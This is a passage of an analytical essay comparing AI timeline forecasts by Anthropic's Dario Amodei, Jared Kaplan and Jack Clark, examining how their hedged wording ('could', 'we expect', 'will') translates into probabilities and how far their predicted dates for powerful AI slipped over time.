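Kaplan's range of dates began at about the time Anthropic's ended. The disagreement is larger than the dates suggest, because Kaplan was predicting "human-level" AI, which sounds easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold of matching Nobel Prize winners. Taken literally, Kaplan expected the easier milestone to arrive later.

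He probably had something harder in mind, however. In June, at an event for startup founders run by the investment firm Y Combinator, he gave a talk called *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025) and listed what was still missing:

- **Organizational knowledge.** Models would need to know a company as well as someone who had worked there for years.
- **Memory.** They would need to keep track of their progress on very long tasks.
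- **Judgment on fuzzy tasks.** It is easy to reward a model for code that passes its tests, but much harder to reward it for a good joke, a good poem or good taste in research.

Kaplan added that models would have to handle more complex tasks and progress from text to images and eventually robotics, while Amodei's powerful AI only has to operate existing robots through a computer. Kaplan also imagined millions of models eventually doing the work of the whole scientific community, which is close to Amodei's "country of geniuses." If Kaplan included all this in human-level AI, his threshold was at least as high as Amodei's, and a slightly later date would make sense.

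Kaplan gave no year in the June talk. He said that "over the next few years" AI might become able to do tasks that take people days, weeks, months or even years. He based this on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months.

At that rate, the hour and a half that METR measured for OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 would grow to a 40-hour working week around January 2028, a working month in early 2029, and a working year in the spring of 2031. So the trend was consistent with "the next few years" for tasks lasting weeks, but too slow for "two to three years" if human-level AI has to complete projects lasting months. At the faster 2026 pace, doubling every four months from 12 hours, models would reach a working year in the second half of 2028.

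Kaplan was relaxed about not having a precise date. He told the audience that scaling laws were one way to predict the future, because they suggest a trend will continue, but that it was "really hard to say" in detail how AI would be used.

### A decision between 2027 and 2030

According to The Guardian's *ULTIMATE RISK AI PIONEER WARNS OF DANGER OF HUMANS LOSING CONTROL*, Kaplan said in December 2025 that people would have to decide whether to let AI train itself, and that the decision could come between 2027 and 2030. He considered self-training a grave risk because it was "kind of like letting AI kind of go".

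Kaplan's range implies that AI could become able to train itself in those years, because the decision about whether to let it do so becomes pressing only when AI can, or nearly can. But a company could face the decision and say no, so his forecast could be right even if no AI had trained its successor. A company could also face the decision early, while the capability was still only expected.

| Statement | What would happen | Date | How firmly |
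|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, written testimony, June 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "could be buildable" |
| Clark to LaHood, June 2025 | "Truly transformative technology" | End of 2026 | "we expect" |
| Clark to Moulton, June 2025 | "Very powerful systems" | June 2034 at the latest | "going to get built" |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI fully trains its successor | End of 2027; end of 2028 | About 30%; more than 60% |
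| Kaplan, via Azhar, April 2025 | Human-level AI | April 2027 to April 2028 | "likely" |
| Kaplan at Y Combinator, June 2025 | AI does tasks that take people weeks, months or years | "The next few years" | "may" |
| Kaplan, via The Guardian, December 2025 | A decision on letting AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | "could" |

Amodei, Kaplan and Clark gave fairly similar estimates for AI that builds AI. Amodei and Kaplan both started their ranges in 2027, and Clark's central estimate of about August 2028 falls well inside Kaplan's range. The main difference is that Kaplan's range ends almost three years later than Amodei's.

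Even there, Amodei may not have disagreed. In a passage quoted in the online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, he wrote that a country of geniuses would exist "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". So he also named 2030 as an outer limit, for a threshold at least as demanding. Much of the apparent gap between the two men arises because Amodei usually mentioned only the near end of his range, whereas Kaplan gave The Guardian both ends.

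The 2025 differences over powerful AI are harder to reconcile. Clark told Congress that Anthropic expected a transformation by the end of 2026, but Kaplan's earliest date for human-level AI was four months after that. Kaplan may have had a higher threshold in mind, but his statements don't define it well enough to tell.

### Did anyone object?

Kaplan did not say in any of these statements that the company's date was wrong. That is weak evidence that he agreed with it, because a co-founder has reasons not to contradict the chief executive in public, and he could differ by giving a later date without saying that he disagreed.

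The official date may have been a minority view inside Anthropic. Redwood Research's analyst wrote in late 2025 that he knew of nobody at the company except Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. This is the impression of one well-connected outsider who had not surveyed the staff. But it fits Kaplan's dates, and it suggests that many of the people building the technology would have given a later date than the company forecast Clark presented to Congress as what "we expect".

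## How sure did they say they were?

Anthropic wrote "we expect" in the forecast that Redwood Research treated as the company's official one. In other statements from early 2025, the company and its executives wrote "could", "possibly", "most likely", "almost certainly" and "will" about much the same event, and they rarely gave a probability. How badly a missed date reflects on them depends on what they meant by these words.

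### From "could" to "will"

From weakest to strongest, the phrases run roughly as follows:

| Wording | Where | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| "could", "as early as", "as soon as" | *Machines of Loving Grace*; the March 2025 letter to the White House | The event is possible by then |
| "possibly" | Paris statement, February 2025 | The same |
| "a decent chance" | Amodei, January 2026 | A real probability, perhaps 30% to 60% |
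| "most likely", "we expect" | DeepSeek essay; the web page introducing the letter | Usually more than 50% |
| "a very strong chance" | Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps 80% or more |
| "almost certainly" | Paris statement | About 90% or more |
| "will" | The March 2025 letter | The event happens |

Saying that powerful AI "could" arrive in 2026 commits an executive to almost nothing, since it would be true even if the executive thought the chance was 2%. But a company doesn't normally write to the White House about a 2% chance without adding that it is remote, so officials would reasonably have assumed that Anthropic meant a much higher chance.

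People hear "will" so often from companies and politicians that they discount it, though the word literally leaves no room for failure. Redwood Research's analyst took "will" in the letter to mean a probability of perhaps 80%. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50%, and that "could" was consistent with about 25%. Most people would give "almost certainly" a higher probability than his figure for "will", even though it is literally the weaker phrase.

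### How differently people read such words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office responsible for the warning, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but learned that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

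Kent described the episode in a 1964 essay and proposed fixed meanings for such words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about six points. He gave "possible" no number, because he wanted analysts to use it only when they could not estimate the odds. American intelligence agencies now have a similar scale, on which "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also defines its terms for probability. "Very likely", for example, means at least 90%. In studies published from 2009 onward, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities these terms meant in sentences from the IPCC's reports. People's estimates were too close to 50%, so they gave "very likely" a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" a higher one.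 Their estimates also varied with what they already believed about climate change. They came closer to the intended meanings when the researchers printed the number beside the term.

None of this research was about AI forecasts. Anthropic's readers had a harder task than the IPCC's because the company published no scale linking its words to probabilities. If people interpret its words in the same way, they will take "almost certainly" to mean a lower probability than Anthropic intended. They may also take "could" to mean close to an even chance, particularly if they already expect AI to arrive soon.

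The mismatch between Anthropic's letter and its web page may have been innocent. Kent's colleagues differed by 60 percentage points over the meaning of a phrase they had approved, so whoever wrote the web page may have honestly believed that "we expect" was a fair summary of the letter's "could".

### Four wordings of one forecast

Anthropic sent its letter to the White House science office on 6 March 2025. It put its firmest claim in the introduction, where Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" and asked the government to treat the technology as a critical national asset. The more cautious claim comes on the next page, after the definition of powerful AI. With the essay and the web page, that makes four versions:

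| Where | Wording | Latest date allowed | Redwood's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | None | Much weaker than the web page |
| Letter, after the definition | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None | Perhaps 25% by early 2027 |
| Letter, introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | 20 January 2029 | Perhaps 80% |
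| Web page | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | More than 50% |

On the web page, Anthropic gave the letter's nearer date with nearly the same confidence it had expressed about the later one, and attributed the claim to the essay.

The wording also shifts within the letter. Anthropic wrote that it "anticipates" powerful AI "could" emerge, which commits it only to a possibility, though it sounds like a forecast. In the conclusion, "We believe" replaced "will", and the claim was about "extremely powerful AI technology", which the letter doesn't define. "We believe" hardly lowers the probability, but it makes the sentence a report of Anthropic's opinion, which remains true even if the technology never arrives.

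Anthropic was more direct about some of the letter's other forecasts. It projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of electricity, and it asked the government to aim for 50 more gigawatts for the AI industry by that year. It anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, a period ending between March 2027 and March 2029. But the letter gave no probability for powerful AI in 2027, so an official deciding whether to approve that many power plants could not have learned from it whether the chance was 25% or 60%.

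The letter's two main claims partly limit each other. If "will" means an 80% chance of powerful AI by 20 January 2029, with no chance before October 2026 and a constant monthly chance after that, then the chance by the end of June 2027 is about 41%. If "will" means 95%, it is about 62%. Anyone who believed the introduction should therefore have taken "could" quite seriously, and the web page's "we expect" was fair if "will" meant 95%. But Anthropic may have thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive in 2028 than in 2027, in which case both figures are too high.

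The strongest version was repeated most widely. Redwood Research built its analysis around the web page's sentence, which it attributed to the recommendations, and noted in a footnote that the wording in the letter and the essay was weaker. In February 2026 Patel told Amodei that Anthropic had predicted "we will have" such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei didn't object. He replied that the description came from his essay, where he had said that powerful AI "might" come, and then told Patel that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". That statement is firmer than anything in the essay, although he called the date a hunch.

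### Paris and the outer limit

The Paris statement is unusual because it includes a latest date. After the AI Action Summit there in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". If 2030 ends without anything like this, that will be strong evidence that the forecast was wrong, although "almost certainly" allows a small chance of a later arrival.

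The statement's "possibly" for the nearer date is weaker than the "most likely" Amodei had written in the DeepSeek essay about two weeks earlier. No setback in AI research explains the change. He may have chosen "possibly" to be diplomatic in a statement addressed to governments, or the outer limit may have made a firm claim about the nearer date unnecessary.

Less than four weeks after the summit, Anthropic told the White House in a letter that powerful AI would exist by January 2029. That is almost two years before the end-of-2030 limit in the Paris statement, and the letter left out "almost certainly". Taken literally, the letter is much bolder. On Redwood's reading of "will", the two statements are compatible, since someone could reasonably give powerful AI an 80% chance by January 2029 and a 95% chance by the end of 2030.

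People who retold the Paris statement tended to keep the date to which Anthropic had committed itself least and drop both the "possibly" and the outer limit. Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns*, a reposted news story, claimed in its headline that AI "will match" a country of geniuses by 2026. According to A Letter a Day, the moderator at Davos in January 2026 also left out both when citing what Amodei had said in Paris.

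Amodei discussed the summit again on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). He was disappointed by the leaders who had met in Paris. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), he warned them that people would look back "in 2026 and 2027". He expected some of the leaders to look like fools, and said much of his own thinking came from not wanting to look like one.

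He evidently thought those years would settle something and was willing to risk some of his reputation on it. But the leaders in Paris could look complacent by 2027 even without powerful AI, because much better models and a few serious accidents might be enough. Fear of looking foolish also gives a forecaster a reason to hedge, so the remark is weak evidence of how likely he thought powerful AI was.

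### The first numbers

Amodei began to give percentages later in 2025. In a July interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said there was "maybe 20 or 25%" chance that models would stop improving within the next two years. He said he had become more confident about the technology, though not about how quickly companies would adopt it or when it would produce medical cures.

If there was a one-in-four chance of a stall by July 2027, he can't have been much more than 75% sure of powerful AI by then, unless he thought it might arrive before the stall. A risk that large is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly" for any date in 2027, but Anthropic had used that phrase only for 2030.

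The fullest answer came in the February 2026 interview, when Patel asked why Amodei thought powerful AI was one year away and not ten. Amodei said he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, which means by February 2036. He accounted for the remaining 10% as follows:

- **Disruption, about 5%.** AI companies might be thrown into turmoil, or an invasion of Taiwan might destroy the factories that make advanced chips.
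- **Tasks that are hard to check, about 5%.** Developers can't test a plan for a mission to Mars, a novel, or a fundamental discovery such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR as easily as they can test code.

He was almost certain that progress on tasks that are easy to check would carry over to tasks that are hard to check, and said this was already happening. Barring disruption, he thought AI would be able to do software engineering from start to finish in one or two years. But powerful AI can't arrive until AI can also handle the tasks that are hard to check.

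Later in the interview, Patel asked when AI would match a video editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei replied that a country of geniuses could do the job, and that he had a "50/50" hunch this was one to two years away, or "maybe more like one to three". He put the chance of it happening within ten years at "99%, 95%", although he had earlier said it was hard to go much higher than 90%. A forecaster who is 90% sure expects to be wrong ten times as often as one who is 99% sure.

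These numbers are loose, but they are more informative than any of the verbal descriptions. A month earlier, Amodei had said powerful AI had "a decent chance" of arriving in one to two years, and the interview suggests he meant about 50%. His essays gave no central estimate, but the interview puts it somewhere between February 2028 and February 2029, depending on whether the hunch covers two years or three.

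### Did his confidence fall?

In Paris the outer limit was 2030 and Anthropic was almost certain of it. A year later Amodei was 90% sure of 2036. He seems to have become less confident, but the comparison depends on three assumptions:

1. "Almost certainly no later than 2030" means a 95% chance by 31 December 2030.
2. The Paris statement, which Anthropic published, expresses Amodei's own view.
3. Both forecasts are about the same capability. This is plausible, since both refer to a country of geniuses, though in Paris it was one that AI would be "akin to".

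On these assumptions, the chance of missing 2030 was 5% in February 2025. In February 2026, Amodei left a 10% chance that powerful AI would not exist by 2036. If it doesn't exist by 2036, it will also have missed 2030, so the chance of missing 2030 was now at least 10%, at least double the figure from a year earlier.

How much further it rose depends on how Amodei would have distributed the remaining probability across years. One simple assumption is that he gave even odds by February 2029 and, if powerful AI had not arrived by then, the same chance of arrival in each following year. That chance would have to be about 21% a year to reach 90% by February 2036. Under this assumption, the chance of powerful AI existing by the end of 2030 would be 68%, well below the 95% in the Paris statement.

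The same calculation with his other figures gives these chances of powerful AI by the end of 2030:

| His ten-year figure | Even odds by February 2028 | Even odds by February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 68% |
| 95% | 78% | 73% |
| 99% | 88% | 82% |

Every figure is below 95%, but they all assume a constant yearly chance, which may be misleading. Amodei told Patel he had "very high conviction" that powerful AI would arrive within a few years, which suggests he put most of the probability before 2031 and very little in the years after. If so, his figure for 2030 could have been almost as high as his figure for 2036. If his ten-year figure was 90%, his confidence would have fallen by only about five points, and if it was 99%, his confidence need not have fallen at all.

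The result also depends on what "almost certainly" means. If it means 87%, the bottom of Kent's range, Amodei could have been as sure of 2030 in February 2026 as Anthropic had been a year earlier.

The date by which Amodei gave even odds may have moved less than the date by which he claimed near-certainty. If "most likely" in the DeepSeek essay means more than 50%, it implies even odds by December 2027 at the latest. If his 2026 hunch meant even odds within two years, by February 2028, that date had become only two months later, while the date for near-certainty had become about five years later. If he meant within three years, the date for even odds had become fourteen months later, and he had grown more cautious about both dates.

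There is little sign that new evidence made Amodei less confident. He had already raised both Taiwan and hard-to-check tasks with Fridman in 2024, and in the months before the 2026 interview he had become more impressed by what models could do. More likely, nobody worked out a probability for the Paris statement, a short appeal to governments in which Anthropic also wrote "Time is short". The 90% is better evidence of what Amodei believed because Patel kept asking him how sure he was. The apparent fall in confidence may mostly reflect this difference in how the two claims were made.

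### Honest doubt or a free option

Amodei has a good defense of his hedges. If he sees an even chance of powerful AI within two or three years, then writing that it could be one to two years away but might take considerably longer describes his view accurately. It would be misleading to drop the caveat or to refuse to discuss a possibility he takes seriously. He also took a risk by naming years instead of saying "soon". Redwood's analyst knew of no other AI company with an official date and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for giving one.

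The company's spending fits this defense. Patel asked why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors if it expected a country of geniuses. Amodei said the company has to reserve data centers a year or two in advance. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and if that continued it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered enough computing power for $1 trillion and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so he planned for hundreds of billions.

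Amodei attributed most of this caution to uncertainty about how fast customers would adopt AI. Even without that uncertainty, someone who sees a 50% or even a 90% chance of powerful AI by a given date should not bet a company on it if being wrong means bankruptcy. Anthropic's restraint therefore shows that he treated his dates as uncertain when the company's money was at stake, as he had told the public they were, but it doesn't show that he secretly doubted them.

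The argument against the hedges is that they let a speaker get attention for a date without being held responsible if it turns out to be wrong. Amodei had predicted that people would leave out his doubts, and Anthropic did so on its own web page.

A simple calculation shows what a vague word can be worth. Redwood Research's analyst gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. Suppose someone begins by trusting him and Anthropic equally as forecasters, then waits to see what happens. Whoever gave the outcome a higher probability should gain trust, in proportion to how much higher it was:

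| What Anthropic meant | If powerful AI doesn't arrive, the analyst gains by a factor of | If it does arrive, Anthropic gains by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 25% ("could") | 1.25 | About 4 |
| 50% ("we expect", at its weakest) | 1.9 | About 8 |
| 95% ("will", taken almost literally) | 19 | About 16 |

A forecaster who sincerely says 25% loses little if the event doesn't happen and gains a lot if it does. This is fair, because the forecaster thought the event was unlikely. It becomes unfair if Anthropic can choose afterward which row applies to its claim. If powerful AI arrives on time, people will remember "will" and "we expect", and the company might get sixteen times the credit. If it doesn't, the company can point to "could" and lose almost nothing. Publishing a percentage in advance would prevent this, as would giving a latest date, as the Paris statement did.

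I don't have to suppose bad faith for this to matter.

Different people at Anthropic may have written the letter and the web page, each believing their wording was right, but the company benefits from the ambiguity either way.

Redwood's analyst accepted that one miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast. He asked only that the people who predicted powerful AI admit the miss and change their views if it doesn't arrive on time. In that case, Amodei can truthfully say that he gave only an earliest date in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Anthropic can't say that about its web page, where it wrote "we expect".

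## Did the dates slide or hold?

Amodei's predicted date for powerful AI moved later between November 2024 and June 2026, by roughly five to eight months for each year that passed, so the predicted wait still got shorter. Comparing only two of his statements can give a very different answer, because some pairs show no change in the date and others suggest that powerful AI was getting no closer.

### The dates side by side

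Converted to calendar dates, the statements look like this. "Late 2026" means October to December, and "early 2027" means January to March:

| When | Threshold | Words | Earliest | Latest | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2023, to Patel | Lower: seems well educated for an hour | "two or three years" | August 2025 | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| 26 June 2024, to Tangen | Lower: better than most humans at most things | "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" | January 2025 | December 2027 | July 2026 |
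| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | "as early as 2026" | January 2026 | None | None |
| November 2024, to Fridman | Powerful AI | "by 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 | January 2027 |
| January 2025, at Davos | Country of geniuses | Two to three years | January 2027 | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| Late January 2025, DeepSeek essay | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "2026-2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 | January 2027 |
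| February 2025, Paris statement (Anthropic) | Akin to a country of geniuses | "possibly by 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | December 2027, with an outer limit of 2030 | January 2027 |
| March 2025, letter to the White House (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | October 2026 | December 2027 | May 2027 |
| March 2025, web page (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | "late 2026 or early 2027" | October 2026 | March 2027 | January 2027 |
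| April 2025, interpretability essay | Country of geniuses | "as soon as 2026 or 2027" | January 2026 | December 2027 | January 2027 |
| 26 January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | "as little as 1–2 years" | January 2027 | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| February 2026, to Patel | Country of geniuses | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 | February 2028 or 2029 | August 2027 or February 2028 |
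| 10 June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI, if scaling continues | "only a year or two longer" | June 2027 | June 2028 | December 2027 |

The forecasts to Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) and to Tangen in 2024 were about systems weaker than powerful AI, so they can't show whether its predicted date moved.

The midpoint, halfway between the earliest and latest dates, makes ranges of different lengths comparable. It isn't Amodei's central estimate, which he seldom gave. In November 2024, for example, he told Fridman that the most likely outcome was a mild delay relative to "2026 or 2027", so his best guess then was probably later than the midpoint.

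The table omits his answer on stage at Davos in January 2026 because he gave no number that would fit. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he could easily see how powerful AI "could take a few years", but found it very hard to see how it could take longer. He guessed that it would come faster than people imagined.

In a list of AI leaders' predictions on his website, Glenn Lockwood treats Amodei's "as early as 2026" and "2026-2027" as "effectively the same thing", and notes that Amodei repeated the timeframe in January 2025. Both phrases give 2026 as the earliest date, but only "2026-2027" would be wrong if powerful AI arrived in 2040.

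### Measuring the slip

The slip ratio is how much later the forecast date moved, divided by the time between the two statements. A ratio of 0 means the date held, and 1 means the predicted wait stayed the same length. A ratio above 1 means the wait grew longer, and a negative ratio means the forecaster moved the date earlier.

The midpoint of Amodei's predicted range for AI's arrival was January 2027 when he spoke to Fridman in November 2024, and July 2027 in the January 2026 essay. It moved 6 months later over 14 months, or about 0.4 months for each month that passed.

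A month later he told Patel that his hunch was one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". The midpoint of the longer window is February 2028, so his predicted date had slipped by 13 months over a 15-month period, or about 0.9 months per month.

These ratios imply very different arrival dates. If a date keeps slipping at the same rate, the remaining wait is the current distance divided by one minus the ratio. In January 2026, the midpoint of Amodei's window put powerful AI 18 months away. With a ratio of 6/14, it would take about 31 months to arrive, until the late summer of 2028. In February, the longer window put it 24 months away. With a ratio of 13/15, it would take 180 months, until 2041. The large gap between these dates depends on a few extra words in a conversation. Neither date is a sensible forecast, because Amodei may not keep revising at a constant rate.

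The starting point matters as much as the end. These are the ratios for five starting statements, using both midpoints and earliest dates, with "one to three years" as the February window:

| Starting statement | Midpoint, to January 2026 | Midpoint, to February 2026 | Earliest date, to January 2026 | Earliest date, to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman, November 2024 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
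| Davos, January 2025 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek essay, late January 2025 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Letter, March 2025 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Web page, March 2025 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Someone defending Amodei could compare his Davos remarks in January 2025 with the essay a year later, which gives a ratio of 0. A critic could compare the DeepSeek essay, published about a week after Davos, with the February 2026 interview and find that his forecast put powerful AI no closer after 13 months.

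Amodei probably didn't move his estimate by six months in the week between Davos and the DeepSeek essay. "Two to three years" and "2026-2027" are both rough estimates, and converting them to months makes them look more precise than they are. A six-month difference in phrasing adds 0.5 to the ratio when the interval is only a year.

Measured from some starting points, the earliest dates slipped more than the midpoints because the early ranges began in January 2026. A range of two calendar years starts on 1 January of the first year, however close that is, whereas "one to two years" always starts at least a year away. The comparison least affected by loose wording is between Amodei's two long essays, which use the same definition of powerful AI and both give an earliest date. That date was January 2026 in the October 2024 essay and January 2027 in the essay 15 months later, so it slipped 12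 months in 15, a ratio of 0.8.

The latest dates give a ratio of only 0.07 between the Fridman interview and the January essay. If the "mild delay" Amodei expected in 2024 was about six months, his best guess was already July 2027, so his midpoint had not moved either. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the DeepSeek essay, where he called 2026 and 2027 the most likely years and mentioned no delay.

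Amodei's answers in the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, support almost any conclusion about whether the dates slid or held. He gave one to two years, stretched it to three, and then recalled his earlier forecast as "2026, maybe 2027" and said that this was still his hunch. Measured from November 2024, these answers give ratios of about 0.5, 0.9 and 0.

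His dates for software engineering show how noisy such answers can be. On 20 January 2026 he told the Davos audience that models might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, which puts the midpoint in October 2026. In the interview with Patel less than a month later, he said end-to-end coding was one to two years away, which puts the midpoint in August 2027. The date had apparently moved ten months in less than one month, so the ratio of movement to elapsed time was more than 10.

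Amodei probably hadn't become that much more pessimistic. At Davos he described what might happen, while Patel pressed him on what he was sure of. He told Patel that he was making "much weaker claims here than I believe".

Fitting a straight line through all ten midpoints for powerful AI or its near equivalents avoids having to choose a pair of statements to compare. On that line, the predicted date moves about 0.5 months later for every month that passed, or 0.6 with the longer February window. Without the June 2026 statement, which depended on scaling continuing, the figures are about 0.4 and 0.65. The estimate of five to eight months a year comes from these figures. It is rough, because seven of the ten statements come from the six months before May 2025 and the other three from 2026, so the slope mostly reflects the difference between two clusters.

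### Always two to three years away?

In April 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, accused Amodei of still putting something very like AGI two to three years away, twenty months after he had given Patel the same estimate. The commenter compared him with Elon Musk, who had said nearly every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars would arrive within a year.

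Amodei's August 2023 forecast had a midpoint of February 2026, and his January 2025 forecast at Davos had a midpoint of July 2027, so the midpoint moved 17 months later in 17 months. The charge that his dates slid would be right if both forecasts had been about the same thing, but they were about different things.

The article's author replied by quoting Amodei. In 2023 he had described a model that seems well educated for an hour, and in 2025 a country of geniuses. The author argued that it was reasonable to give these different dates, and that Amodei had signaled some uncertainty about both. Another participant agreed that the statements weren't obviously inconsistent, but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

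The critic wasn't persuaded, because a "generally well-educated human" and a "highly intelligent" person sounded much the same to the critic, who had never seen Amodei explain the difference. Another reply was that talking like a smart person is quite different from doing original scientific research.

The critic was wrong to treat these two statements as evidence that Amodei moved a date. He had already distinguished the conversational test from harder thresholds in the 2023 interview, and he defined powerful AI in the October 2024 essay.

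But statements Amodei made after the exchange support the suspicion behind the charge better than the critic's example does. His estimate for powerful AI was "1–2 years" in January 2026 and a "year or two" in June, so the midpoint moved from July to December 2027, five months later in five months. That is a ratio of 1, as in the critic's example, but here the threshold stayed the same.

But five months is a short time, and the June window was for how long scaling has to continue. Amodei was also telling legislators why they should hurry, so he may have been repeating a familiar phrase without working out the date again. If he said "a year or two" for a third time in 2027, it would be much harder to explain this way.

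The evidence so far also doesn't support the comparison with Musk. By the critic's account, Musk's deadlines passed year after year and he replaced them with new ones. Amodei has been naming dates for powerful AI for only about two years, and his range from November 2024 runs through December 2027. The midpoint of his forecasts was 26 months away in November 2024 and 18 months away in June 2026, so it got only 8 months closer in 19 months.

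Other participants questioned whether anyone should pay attention to chief executives. One wrote that heads of AI companies have every incentive to give the earliest dates they can, and that nobody relies on tobacco executives to judge whether tobacco is safe. The article's author replied that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years might reasonably ask the car industry.

An executive may know more than outsiders and still have a reason to give an earlier date. This bias would make the dates too early from the start, so they would have to move later as time passed. One might expect a slip ratio of 0.5 from a company head who believes the forecast but is too optimistic, though the ratio doesn't prove that this is what happened.

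### When a later date is sound

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", and that he wouldn't be surprised if his date for powerful AI was wrong by the same amount. By that standard, nothing in the table is a serious miss, since the largest movement in the midpoint is 13 months.

But "plus or minus" suggests errors in both directions. His midpoints for powerful AI have varied, but none falls before January 2027.

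He also treats a one-year error as serious when Anthropic's money is at stake. Fortune (2026) quoted him explaining that Anthropic limits its orders for computing power because being "just off by a year" on revenue growth could bankrupt the company. A one-year error might matter just as much to governments deciding how quickly to pass safety laws.

A forecaster is often right to move a date later, sometimes without any new evidence about the technology. Suppose someone gives powerful AI an equal chance of arriving in each month of 2026 and 2027, and no chance outside those years. The average arrival date is the beginning of January 2027. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, only the months of 2027 remain, and the average becomes July 2027. Their forecast has moved six months later over twelve months, a ratio of 0.5.

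A forecaster can be consistent even with a ratio of 1. If they see an even chance of success in each coming year, their central estimate will always be one year away. But if the chance really were 50% each year, ten failures in a row would happen only about one time in a thousand. Long before the tenth failure, the forecaster should have concluded that the yearly chance was much lower and moved the date much later.

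This reasoning can't explain much of the shift in Amodei's forecast. His range began on 1 January 2026, and he published *The Adolescence of Technology* 25 days later. When he told Patel the following month that a country of geniuses clearly didn't exist yet, hardly any of the range had passed. Even by June, removing the months that had passed would have moved the midpoint only from January to about March 2027, but it had moved to December.

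The rest of the movement needs another reason. Amodei could see Anthropic's unreleased models, and may have concluded that none of those due in the first half of 2026 would qualify. That would have been a good reason to drop the beginning of the range. But the evidence he described in public pointed toward earlier dates:

- In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. He presented this as progress since 2024.
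- He told Patel that AI coding tools were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier.
- He said scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

The effect of the coding tools was still modest. At a 20% speedup, 18 months of progress would take 15 months, which would bring the date forward by only about three months, but he moved the date later.

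Amodei also wrote in a footnote that he had become more confident over time that AI would surpass human ability in all areas. Someone can become surer that an event will happen and still move back the date they expect it. For example, a forecaster might stop expecting such AI in 2026 while worrying less that progress will stall for decades. Amodei didn't explain his dates this way.

Before a forecast range opens, new evidence should move an unbiased forecast earlier about as often as later. A forecaster who already expects to give a later date next year should give it now. One move to a later date proves little, since the evidence may simply have been disappointing. A long series of moves to later dates suggests that the original date was too early for a reason the forecaster hasn't corrected.

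Amodei's record is too short and noisy to fail this test outright. More seriously, he didn't announce a revision or explain one. In January 2026 he presented "1–2 years" as what he had written in 2024, although it made the earliest date a year later. In February he gave a longer range, then a few minutes later restated the older one as his current hunch. A reader can't tell whether he had learned something that ruled out most of 2026 or had only changed his wording.

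### How other forecasters moved

Demis Hassabis is a useful comparison because he runs a competing company and has similar incentives. In 2025 he gave an even chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. At Davos in January 2026 he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, so his slip ratio over that year is 0.

Hassabis also explained why remarkable progress in coding hadn't changed his date. Models were getting better at solving existing problems, but he thought coming up with the right question or a new hypothesis was much harder. He suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained. This makes his forecast easier to check, because he would have a clear reason to bring his date forward if models began to produce important scientific questions of their own.

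However, Hassabis had an easier date to keep, and holding steady doesn't show that his date is right. A forecaster can keep a 2030 date through a disappointing year, but has to account for every few months when the forecast begins in 2026.

Forecasters outside the companies changed their dates in different directions. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, moved its dates earlier. But on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026. Amodei's change to a later date could therefore seem unusually cautious compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast, or typical compared with the one on Metaculus.

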